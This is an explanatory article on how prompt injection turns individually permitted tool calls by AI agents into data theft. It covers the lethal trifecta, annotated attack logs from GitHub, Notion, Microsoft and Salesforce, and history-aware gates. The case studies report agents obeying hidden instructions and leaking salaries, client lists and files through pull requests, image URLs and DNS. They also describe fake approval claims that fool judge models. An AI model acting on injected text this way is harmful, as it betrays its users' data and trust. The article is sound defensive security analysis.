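# Individually valid tool calls that combine into an attack across an agent's session

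## Agents, prompt injection and the three capabilities that allow data theft

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads their results. People use agents to sort email, search company files, book travel and write software, so they give them access to mailboxes, disks and the web. An attacker who can place text where an agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, may be able to get the agent to open a private document and send the contents out. The attacker doesn't need a password or a bug in any tool, because the agent has permission to take each of the steps that together steal the data.

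### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer wraps it in an ordinary program, the host, and gives the host a set of functions that the model can request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the division of labour: the model emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation. One round goes like this:

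1. The host sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. For each tool the list gives a name, a description and a schema, which sets out the arguments that the tool takes.
2. The model replies with a *tool call*, a request to run one named function with given arguments. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the function is `get_weather` and the arguments are a city and a unit of temperature.
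3. The host checks the call and, if the call passes, runs the function.
4. The host adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model either requests another call, which starts the round again, or writes its final answer.

The check in step 3 covers form and permission. To pass the form check, the tool must exist and the arguments must fit the schema. If a required argument is missing, the host can return an error message, and according to Anthropic, Claude will then retry two or three times with corrections. Permission is harder to check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates authentication (establishing who is making a request) from authorization (deciding whether policy allows it). An agent can hold a valid credential for a mailbox and still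 lack the authority to use it for a particular action on a particular person's behalf.

Since the model never runs anything itself, step 3 is the natural place for a defence. An email, for example, goes out only if the host sends it. However, developers can easily overlook that Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers. Anthropic says these calls have usually finished by the time the developer's program learns of them, so a check in the developer's own host would usually come too late to stop them.

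Step 4 matters because each new request to the model contains all the original messages, the model's earlier replies and the tool results so far. If the agent reads an email in the second round, the model still receives that email in the ninth. A model's context window is the stretch of text it can take in at once, and a *session* is everything an agent reads and does within one context window, from the first request until the agent starts afresh.

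### Why a model follows text that it was only meant to read

In a *prompt injection*, the agent reads material containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Both attacks mix trusted and untrusted material in one place.

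Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but is harder to fix. Developers can end SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the user's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model has no equivalent separation. It receives a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and a hidden line in the CV tells the model to approve the candidate, the model receives both instructions as tokens in the same sequence. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix as SQL injection does.

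Model developers try to supply the missing boundary by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that mark its role, such as *user* for the person giving orders and *tool* for results from outside. They train the model to follow instructions in *user* text and to treat *tool* text only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the tag's effect. They then gave the models sentences written in the manner of a user but wrapped in *tool* tags. The writing style affected the probe's results more than the tag did. Across four open models, the probe assigned 76–88% probability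 to *user* and never more than 20% to *tool*.

The same measurement also predicted whether attempts at data theft would succeed. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts in which an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send out a private file. Only the text framing the command varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the probe gave the command the lowest *user* readings and in 70% where it gave the highest. The probes cover models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the explanation of what happens inside the model may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

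Those systems have improved. In 2025 Willison called the odds that a model would obey a hostile web page "very good", which no longer fairly describes the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of injections from third-party content in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's figure of zero successful attacks on its model Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

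An attacker, though, can try more than once. OpenAI reports that on 1,810 curated attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Opus 5, The Decoder gives 2.0% after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test. Suppose each hostile email has a 0.21% chance of working, the complement of OpenAI's internal figure of 99.79%, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* emails is then 1 − 0.9979ⁿ, which passes one half at about 330 emails. This is only a rough guide to scale, because real attempts are not independent and real attacks differ from those in tests. But sending 330 emails costs almost nothing, so anyone securing an agent should plan for an injection to succeed.

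### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

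Nobody had broken a rule that the operating system enforced. Hardy attributed the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the licence from the staff and the permissions of whoever ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. The write to the billing file would have failed under the user's permissions alone.

An agent under prompt injection is the same sort of deputy. It legitimately has its user's access to mail and files, and an attacker who lacks that access can use the agent's by supplying text. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a way around authorization, because content that arrives through a tool acts with the human user's authority. A permission check that tests only whether the agent may take an action will pass, because the agent does have permission.

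Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The compiler would write its statistics through the staff's reference and its debugging output through the user's. This works because a compiler is ordinary code and will reliably keep the two references separate. David C argues that a language model will not, calls it "inherently confusable", and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call. On that view, the safeguards that matter are those in deterministic code outside the model.

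### The lethal trifecta

Which tools make the worst case a theft? Willison answered in June 2025 with a list of three capabilities that he called the *lethal trifecta*:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Any tool or display feature that allows this is an *outward channel*.

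An attacker can trick an agent that combines all three capabilities into fetching its user's data and handing it over. Removing any one of them prevents this theft. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, and without untrusted content the attacker has no way to give the agent orders. If the agent has no outward channel, it may still obey the attacker and open a private file, but it can't send the contents out. It can also still do other harm, such as deleting things, because the trifecta is a test for theft only. Meta later based its Rule of Two on a similar set of three, limiting how many of them one session may combine.

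None of the three capabilities looks alarming by itself. Willison notes that access to private data is one of the most common reasons to give a model tools. An agent reads untrusted content whenever someone asks it to summarize a web page, and sending messages is a routine part of office work. The risk grows as people add tools one at a time, each for a good reason, and they have many to choose from. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to agents.

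A single tool can also supply two or all three capabilities, so counting an agent's tools is a poor way to count its capabilities. An email inbox contains both private data and text from strangers. A tool that fetches web pages can also send data out, because each fetch sends a request to someone's server, and the requested address can contain stolen text. Willison makes the same point about loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. His example of a single tool with all three capabilities is an MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could expose the private data.

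### An office assistant with five tools

The worked example from here on is an invented office assistant for the payroll manager of a small company. Its host gives it the same access to mail and files that the manager has.

| Tool | What it does | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | returns messages from the manager's mailbox | yes | yes | no |
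| `read_file` | returns a document from the company's drive | yes | no | no |
| `fetch_page` | requests a web address and returns the page | no | yes | yes |
| `send_email` | sends a message from the manager's account | no | no | yes |
| `save_note` | stores text that later sessions can read | no | no | no |

The manager writes to an outside accountant and a pension provider most weeks, so the host allows `send_email` to send to addresses outside the company. `save_note` has none of the three capabilities on its own, but whatever the agent saves with it remains after the session ends.

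The manager asks the assistant to go through the new mail and deal with anything that needs doing. One message, from an attacker posing as a business partner, leads to a data theft that takes three tool calls.

1. `read_inbox`, with today's date as its argument. The date is in the right format and the mailbox is the manager's own. The manager has asked for exactly this. The call brings the attacker's text into the session.
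2. `read_file`, with the path of the salary file. The path is valid and the file exists. A payroll manager has every right to open it, and so does an assistant acting for one. The call brings the private data into the session, next to the attacker's text.
3. `send_email`, with a recipient, a subject and a body. The address is well formed, and the host permits outside recipients. The call carries the salaries out.

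The host correctly checked form and permission all three times. No tool malfunctioned, and the attacker never logged in to anything. This is a *read-then-send chain*, a series of permitted calls that brings private data into the session and then sends it out.

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) describes an attack that unfolded in almost the same way. The agent had a set of installed skills, which are packaged abilities much like tools, and none of them was malicious. An attacker who knew which skills were installed impersonated a business partner and emailed the user a request for audit-related correspondence, naming the skill that could send it. The user's prompt had told the agent to handle what was needed. The agent treated that phrase as general permission to act and sent the correspondence to the attacker's inbox. The paper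 also records a case in which the agent, given the same prompt and email, refused to send anything. The user's loose instruction helped the attack succeed, and it is not unusual to give an assistant such an instruction.

The invented assistant did not need all three calls for the attack. The inbox is both private and untrusted, so `read_inbox` followed by `send_email` is enough to steal the manager's correspondence. Removing only `send_email` would not prevent theft, because `fetch_page` can send text out in the address it requests. To break the trifecta by removing tools, the company would have to remove at least two. Removing `send_email` and `fetch_page` leaves no way to send data out, removing `read_inbox` and `read_file` takes away the private data, and removing `read_inbox` and `fetch_page` keeps out untrusted content, provided that no outsider can write to the company drive. With any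 of these pairs removed, the assistant can do little of the job the manager wanted it for.

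## Reading the log of an attack, call by call

The host runs the payroll assistant's tool calls, so it can log each one with its arguments and result. Someone who opens that log after the theft will find three successful calls and no errors. To recognise the attack, they have to note what each call brought into the session or sent out of it. Researchers have published enough detail about attacks on products from GitHub, Notion and Microsoft to annotate the calls in those attacks the same way.

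### How to annotate a log

To read the log, an analyst notes beside each call what it did, why it passed, and which of the three capabilities in the lethal trifecta it supplied. The analyst then looks for a call that used an outward channel when both untrusted content and private data were already in the session. Those two can arrive in either order, because both stay in the session. One call can supply two of the capabilities, as `read_inbox` does in the payroll theft.

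The marks show only that a theft was possible. If the manager asks the assistant to check the new mail, look up a salary and send the figure to the accountant, the log gets the same marks. A reader can tell the two sessions apart by comparing the outgoing message and its recipient with what the user asked for, and by checking whether the message contains anything from the private results earlier in the log. A log that keeps only function names is no use for this, because the evidence is in the arguments and results.

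Text can also enter or leave a session without a tool call. A user may upload a file, and a mail program may display the agent's message hours later. Each of these events should have its own row, even if the host didn't record it, because the Notion and Microsoft attacks can't be understood without them.

### GitHub's MCP server, May 2025

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an agent use tools other people have written, so a developer doesn't have to build a new connection for every service. An MCP server is a program that offers these tools.

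GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read and change repositories, the project folders where programmers keep code. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works through the user's own account, so the agent can also reach anything private in it. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used this to extract private data from a demonstration account. The account had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. Acting as the attacker, they filed an issue (a bug report or request) on the public repository, as any GitHub user can. Then, acting as the user, they asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the open issues.

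| Call | What it did | Why it passed | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the public repository's issues | brought the attacker's text into the session | the user had just asked for it | untrusted content |
| 2. Read the private repositories | brought in details of the user's projects and life | the user's account owns them | private data |
| 3. Open a pull request on the public repository | published those details where anyone could read them | the account may propose changes to its own code | outward channel |

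The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. All three calls went through one server, and the attack did not exploit a bug in that server.

The desktop app also asks the user to confirm each call by default. A careful user would have had good reason to refuse the third call, since nobody had asked for a pull request. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

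GitHub has since worked on both ends of the chain. In August 2025, it announced that the server would scan tool calls involving public repositories and block any that contained an exposed secret, such as an access token (GitHub, 2025). This acts on the last link, but GitHub warns that the scan won't stop leaks of other kinds of data, so a salary could still leak.

In December, GitHub (2025) turned to the first call and began to strip invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. This doesn't stop an instruction written in visible text. In public repositories, an optional lockdown mode also keeps the agent from seeing text written by anyone without push access (the right to change the code directly). Lockdown would have stopped this attack at the first call, because the attacker was an outsider. It would also have hidden honest bug reports from outsiders,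 and a maintainer may have connected the agent to read those reports.

Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, had argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. Lockdown mode makes that claim slightly too strong for this chain, but hostile text can still reach the agent through another tool. Invariant Labs proposed limiting the agent to one repository per session and refusing calls to any other, which would have stopped the second call.

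The same chain of calls appeared in July 2026 in another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which starts an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the vulnerability, which the security firm Noma found and named GitLost. The workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and text, had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and could post a public comment. The annotated log would look almost the same as the one above, except that the agent would post a comment instead of opening a pull request, and no user would be present to refuse it.

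### Notion 3.0, September 2025

Notion is an app for shared documents and databases. Version 3.0 introduced agents that could complete tasks on their own, and within about a day Abi Raghuram published a way to make one leak a company's client list. Willison described the attack on 19 September 2025, and The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) later reported Notion's reply.

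Raghuram's demonstration used Claude Sonnet 4. The attack started with a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but also contained instructions in white text on a white background, which the model would read but a person would not notice.

| Event | What it did | Why it passed | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user uploads the PDF and asks for a summary | brought the attacker's text into the session | the user chose the file | untrusted content |
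| 2. The agent reads the client list | brought in clients' names and the yearly revenue from each | the agent may read documents in the user's workspace | private data |
| 3. The agent calls the search tool with a web address as the query | sent the client data, as part of the address, to the attacker's server | the tool accepts addresses as well as search terms | outward channel |

The first row is not a tool call, so a log of only tool calls would start at the second row. It would show an agent reading a document and running a search, with no sign of an outsider.

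In the third row, the search tool was an outward channel, like `fetch_page`, and the attacker only had to read the server's record of incoming requests. This row is easy to mark wrongly because people think of a search as a way of getting information in. As a short-term fix, Willison suggested stopping the search tool from accepting web addresses, which would have closed the channel whatever the model did.

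Notion chose something less strict. On 22 September it announced better detection of injections, including those in file attachments, and a new approval step before an agent opens a suspicious link or one that the model has generated. Administrators also got a switch to turn off web access. According to Notion's *Custom Agents security features*, an agent built by a customer pauses for confirmation if it generates an address that was not in the user's original prompt.

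Three months later, the security firm PromptArmor got data out of Notion another way. In its *Notion AI*, the hostile file is a CV, and the user asks for help updating a hiring tracker. The agent inserts an image into the tracker, and the image's address contains the tracker's text. Notion displayed a prompt to check whether the user trusted the outside site, but it had already saved the edit, so the user's browser requested the image and sent the data before the user answered. The leaked data included salary expectations and feedback on candidates.

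PromptArmor reported this attack on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies. The report was closed as "not applicable" five days later. PromptArmor published on 7 January, and Notion, which says it had not seen the report until then, deployed a fix that night. The September approval step covered links that the agent opened, but in this attack the browser opened the link. An annotated log still needs a row for the browser's action.

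### Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026

Copilot Cowork is an agent inside Microsoft's office suite, Microsoft 365. It works with the user's permissions across email, files and the chat app Teams. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*, it needs the user's explicit approval before it sends an email or a Teams message.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports an exception. If the recipient is the user, the message is sent immediately, and users have no setting to change this. Even though such a message goes only to the user, opening it can send requests to outside websites, because messages in Teams and Outlook can contain images stored on those sites, which the app then requests.

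The attack also relies on Cowork's ability to obtain "pre-authenticated" download links for sharing files. Anyone with such a link can download the file without logging in.

| Event | What it did | Why it passed | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for a review of the week, and the agent loads a skill file from the internet | brought the attacker's text into the session | the user had uploaded the skill | untrusted content |
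| 2. The agent finds recent documents and gets download links for them | brought in links that open the files | the agent has the user's access to files | private data |
| 3. The agent sends the user a Teams message with images whose addresses contain the links | placed the links where an app would later send them out | messages to oneself need no approval | outward channel, not yet used |
| 4. The user opens the message | made Teams request the images, which gave the attacker the links | the app loads images in messages | outward channel, used |

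The theft happens at the fourth event, after the agent has finished. The agent's log ends with the third event, a note from the user's assistant to the user. An annotator has to know how Teams displays images to see that this note can send data out.

The amount of text sent out is also a poor guide to the damage. A download link is short even when the file it points to is large, and a filter that searches outgoing messages for passages from the company's documents would find none in the link.

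PromptArmor ran the attack five times, and it succeeded every time. The hostile text took up 5 lines of an 81-line skill file. When the model was set to Claude Opus 4.7 instead of the automatic choice, the agent stole more because it searched for recent documents more thoroughly. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate for other wordings or other users, but they show that the attack can work.

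The user had little chance of noticing. Cowork lists the agent's actions, but the list did not show the content of the hostile message, even when the user clicked on the Teams action. PromptArmor adds that a weekly review is the kind of task people schedule to run unattended.

PromptArmor presented this as a risk in the product's design rather than a single bug, and it reports no change by Microsoft to the rule on messages to oneself. It does tell administrators how to block downloads from SharePoint, where the files are stored. This protects the private data rather than closing the outward channel, and it also restricts users, who can then view the protected files only in a browser and cannot download, print or sync them. Microsoft has acted on other reports about the product. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw that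 Microsoft confirmed it had mitigated in August 2026, eight weeks after hearing of it.

### Demonstrations, real attempts and later incidents

Researchers staged all three attacks, and none of their accounts includes a theft from a real user. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", but he expected it to happen eventually.

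Attackers have since shown interest. Microsoft (2026) reported in June observing injection attempts in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. In one, the attacker hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but a model reading the raw text receives. Two months later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. This is good evidence that people are trying such attacks, but not of how often they succeed.

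The models in the three demonstrations are also out of date, and injected text that worked on them may well fail now. Willison reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against newer Claude models in Anthropic's coding tool. He would like more independent confirmation. New cases have kept appearing in other companies' products.

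*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 25 September 2026) reported a set of weaknesses, called SalesBleed, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. Prompt injection could expose those records to an attacker. The data could leave through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to turn a name such as a website's into a numerical address. Looking up a name can pass that name to a server that the domain's owner runs. If the name contains stolen text, the lookup delivers the text even if nobody opens the page.

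Agentforce had leaked data a year earlier through a different channel. In September 2025 Noma showed that a hostile entry in a sales enquiry form could make the agent display an image whose address contained customers' details. Salesforce restricted where images could come from, but its list of approved sites still included an expired domain, which the researchers registered. Salesforce then corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites. A lookup needs no displayed image or link, so anyone annotating an Agentforce log in 2026 would have had to count it as a separate channel.

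The most recent report, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026), covers three similar methods under the name ReLeak. Zero-click attacks don't require the victim to click on anything. The headline describes ReLeak as a campaign, but that word alone doesn't show that anyone has lost data.

### What a vendor's fix protects

Willison had counted more than a dozen such attacks on commercial products by June 2025. He found that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outward channel. Of the three capabilities, the outward channel is the easiest to restrict without ruining the product. An agent that may not open addresses it has made up can still summarise a PDF and search a client list, but it becomes much less useful if it may not read PDFs from outside or see the client list.

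A fix of this kind protects people who use the product as the vendor supplies it, but not those who add tools from elsewhere. Suppose a programmer turns on GitHub's lockdown mode and then connects another company's mail tool to the same agent. A stranger's email can now bring in the hostile text, GitHub's server can supply the private code, and the mail tool can send the code out. GitHub's server receives only a request from the repository owner's account to read the repository, and the mail tool receives only a request to send a message. The attack can work even if neither product has a hole of its own, and neither company has the log that would show the full chain of calls.

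In its help pages, Notion takes responsibility for the safety of its agents and makes customers responsible for the settings for external content. It advises customers to assume that any outside tool they connect can influence the agent, and warns that the tool may leak data. The advice is sound, but it leaves customers to analyze the risk themselves, and Willison doubts that most users who enable these connections understand the threat.

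The payroll assistant has the same weakness. If `fetch_page` comes from an outside supplier, that supplier could limit it to web addresses the manager has typed, so that attackers couldn't use it to send data out. The next hostile email would then instruct the assistant to use `send_email` instead. The supplier can't prevent that and would never learn of it, because only the company's own host handles all five tools.

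## Why a check on each call misses the chain

A host usually uses a *per-call check* to decide whether to run a tool call. The check examines only that call, not the session's history. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) call this the dominant safeguard for agents. It can't reliably stop the payroll theft, because the last call may contain nothing that marks it as a theft.

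### Two sessions with the same last call

Suppose the manager has just hired an outside auditor. In the *auditor session*, the manager types the auditor's address and asks the assistant to email the March salaries there. The assistant calls `read_file` to get the salary table and `send_email` to send it.

The *theft session* is the payroll theft already described, in which the attacker's message supplies the address. In this example, the two `send_email` calls are identical, with the same recipient, subject line and table in the body. The host has never seen the address, and nothing in the address shows who reads the mail there.

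A per-call check receives the same input in both sessions, so it has to treat them alike. If it allows the call, the attacker gets the salaries. If it blocks the call, the auditor doesn't get the file, which is a *false block*, a legitimate call that the defence refuses. Making the decision random doesn't help, because a check that blocks this call with probability *b* stops the auditor's file with probability *b* and misses the theft with probability 1 − *b*. The two error rates add up to 1 for every possible per-call check.

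Real attacks rarely match a legitimate call exactly, but an attacker can get close by injecting instructions to use a dull subject line and an ordinary layout. The recipient is harder to disguise, because the attacker needs an address whose mail they can read.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested how much the history adds. Ray built a pair of cases from the final call of each of 123 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work and injection attacks. The two cases had the same call and the same instruction wording, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other, which made that case unauthorized. Language models then scored the risk of each case, and Ray counted how often the unauthorized case scored higher, with ties counting as half.

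A judge shown only the call must score 0.5 on this test, because the call is the same in both cases of a pair. When the judges could also see where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.967, one with 3 billion scored 0.561, and one with half a billion stayed at 0.5. The smaller models made little or no use of the history, even though it contained the answer. The pairs are artificial, so the scores don't predict accuracy on real sessions.

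### What each kind of check has to go on

In *schema validation*, the host checks that a call has the correct form. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes this syntactic validity from semantic authorization, meaning whether the operation and the information in it are permitted for the task, purpose and destination. The calls in the payroll theft passed schema validation because a model under prompt injection can still produce correctly formed calls.

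A *tool allowlist* checks only the tool's name. It is good at removing tools nobody needs, but `read_inbox`, `read_file` and `send_email` are all on the list because the manager's work requires them.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that tested 20 open-source agent applications, with 998 tools in total, by feeding them automatically varied inputs. The study confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. The figure doesn't separate data theft from other kinds of harm, but it suggests that testing tools one at a time would miss most of the problems in such applications.

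*Argument rules* test the values in a call. The host could limit `read_file` to certain folders, or refuse any message that seems to contain a password. But the manager needs the folder with the salary file, and a filter for salary figures would also block the email to the accountant.

Even a strict rule about a value can't account for where the value came from. In an example from *AGATE* (2026), written instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record. The value is really the server's credential, and whoever controls the domain can read the record. A rule for DNS updates could test the value's length and characters, but the call doesn't show which file the value came from. The agent's permission to read the file doesn't cover sending out its contents.

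*A model that judges one call at a time* can do more, because it can recognise a salary table and flag an attempt to send it to a stranger, but it would also flag the auditor's copy. Ray put judges of this kind in front of a small agent's tools and ran 949 simulated tasks with injection attempts under each condition.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
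| none | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, lenient threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, strict threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The drop from 45 attacks to 30 could be due to chance. The strict judge stopped most of the attacks, but it also blocked 85% of the calls in the 560 tasks where no attack succeeded even without a judge. These are small models, and a better judge would make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't tell two identical calls apart.

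The attacker may also be able to influence the judge. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to 35 malicious instructions. At a fixed threshold, the share of these instructions that went undetected rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The claim had no clear effect on the other three, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Pandey and colleagues tested nine model judges on a subtler leak that even a monitor with a session's full history can't catch without false alarms. The judges approved almost everything when they saw one action at a time, but flagged the leak when they were shown the two revealing sessions side by side.

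### What a fixed list of recipients can do

A per-call check can still stop the theft if the company accepts that it will also block some legitimate emails. Suppose the host lets `send_email` write only to colleagues, the accountant and the pension provider. The check can't distinguish the auditor session from the theft session, so it blocks the email in both, and the manager has to send the auditor's file by hand or ask for the auditor to be added to the list. Whatever the agent has read beforehand, attackers can't use `send_email` to get it out unless they can read mail at a listed address.

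For an assistant with a narrow job, this may be the best defence available. The payroll manager writes to the same two outside organisations most weeks and would rarely notice the restriction, but a sales agent that writes to new customers every day couldn't work under it.

The list has to cover every recipient field, including CC and BCC, and must be stored in the host, where the model can't edit it. `fetch_page` needs its own list, limited to sites whose request logs no attacker can read, because an injected assistant could otherwise send the salaries out in a URL. Entries can also become unsafe, as Salesforce found when its approved sites included an expired domain. Similarly, an attacker who takes over the accountant's mailbox can read whatever the assistant sends there. The list also doesn't control what data goes to a listed recipient, so an injected assistant could still send the whole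 company's salaries to the pension provider.

Per-call checks are also the right tool for stopping harm that a single call causes by itself. A host can block a folder deletion or a payment above a set limit without checking what the agent read earlier.

### Rules that depend on history

To allow the auditor's file and stop the theft, the host has to use what happened before the `send_email` call. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules of this kind can be enforced by *execution monitors*, mechanisms that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. A monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what it will do later or would have done with different inputs.

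Because of those limits, a monitor can enforce a rule only if three things are true of the rule:

1. Each run obeys or breaks the rule on its own, whatever happens in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing it does afterwards can repair the breach.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so at some definite step.

Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*. They have the form "this bad thing never happens". In access control, for example, the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. "Nobody waits forever for a file" is not a safety property, because however long someone has waited, the file may still arrive. "Outsiders learn nothing about the salaries" isn't one either, because whether a message gives away a salary depends partly on what the agent would have written in another run where the salary was different.

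Schneider represents enforceable rules as *security automata*, which move between states as the program runs. His first example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The automaton has two states, and it moves from "no file read" to "file read" when the program reads a file. The "file read" state has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send. Schneider suggested a rule like this to prevent leaks by mobile code, meaning programs that a computer receives from elsewhere and runs.

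The payroll assistant needs only a slightly larger automaton, for the rule "no sending once the session contains both untrusted content and private data". Two bits of memory are enough. One bit, *u*, records whether untrusted content has entered the session, and the other, *p*, records whether private data has. Both start at 0. For each call, the host does the following:

1. If the tool is an outward channel and *u* and *p* are both 1, the host blocks the call.
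2. Otherwise it runs the call. It then sets *u* to 1 if the tool returns untrusted content, and *p* to 1 if the tool returns private data.

Neither bit goes back to 0 during the session, because the text stays in the context window. Applied to the two sessions, using the capabilities already listed for each tool, the rule gives these decisions:

| Session | Call | *u*, *p* before | Decision | *u*, *p* after |
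|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | `read_file` | 0, 0 | allow | 0, 1 |
| Auditor | `send_email` | 0, 1 | allow | 0, 1 |
| Theft | `read_inbox` | 0, 0 | allow | 1, 1 |
| Theft | `read_file` | 1, 1 | allow | 1, 1 |
| Theft | `send_email` | 1, 1 | block | 1, 1 |

The two `send_email` calls are still identical, but the host now allows one and blocks the other. It is applying a *session rule*, whose result depends on both the call and what happened earlier in the session.

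The rule is stricter than "no theft". Reading the inbox sets both bits at once, so the assistant could no longer answer an honest question from the accountant in the same session. As Schneider recognized, a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one its designer wanted, but it may forbid harmless runs, and in the extreme case it forbids every run.

The automaton also depends on the monitor receiving a complete and correct account of the program's steps. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of sending must include them all. For the assistant, that includes `fetch_page`. Calls to a web tool that runs on Anthropic's servers would bypass the host's monitor. The two bits must also be stored where the agent can't change them. If they were a note in the conversation, injected text could contradict them.

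### How much a gate has to remember

Schneider's monitor ends the whole run, whereas an agent's host usually refuses one call and lets the session continue. The host also can't take back an email it has already allowed. Ray extends the theory to this case with a *gate*, which decides on each call before it runs. Ray requires that a gate never allow a call that breaks the rule, and never block or alter anything in a session that obeys it.

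Ray proves that a gate can meet both demands if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell whether a session has broken it yet. When both conditions hold, the gate can run the automaton for the rule and block any call that would lead to a bad state. If the rule is not a safety property, there is some forbidden session in which every step, when it comes, could still belong to a permitted session. The gate has to allow each of those steps, so it allows the whole forbidden session.

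On this account, a designer should work out what information the gate has to store between calls. To ban sending anything after the user withdraws permission, the gate needs one flag. To enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient, it needs a running total for each recipient and day, and a trusted clock. A per-call check stores nothing between calls, so it can't enforce either rule.

A gate still can't enforce some reasonable rules, such as requiring a confirmation after every payment. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a session that would have followed the rule.

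A monitor that can hold an action and release it later can enforce more. *Kairos* (2026) describes one for agents. The monitor applies file changes to a copy that only the agent can see. It can also delay a request whose reply would only report success, and give the agent a stand-in reply so it can continue. The payroll host could hold outgoing mail in the same way, but not `fetch_page`, because the agent needs the page to continue.

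The theorem assumes that the gate has correct facts. A rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients depends on recognising personal data, and a model used for this will make mistakes. A designer can then reduce missed violations only by accepting more false blocks, or the reverse. The two-bit rule avoids this problem because it depends on which tool ran, not on what the text means, but it requires a correct list of each tool's capabilities.

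Ray also warns designers of languages for such rules that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can decide in every case whether a set of rules could ever block anything. A program can always decide this for a more limited language that still covers spending limits and sending bans.

### Evidence from tests on agents

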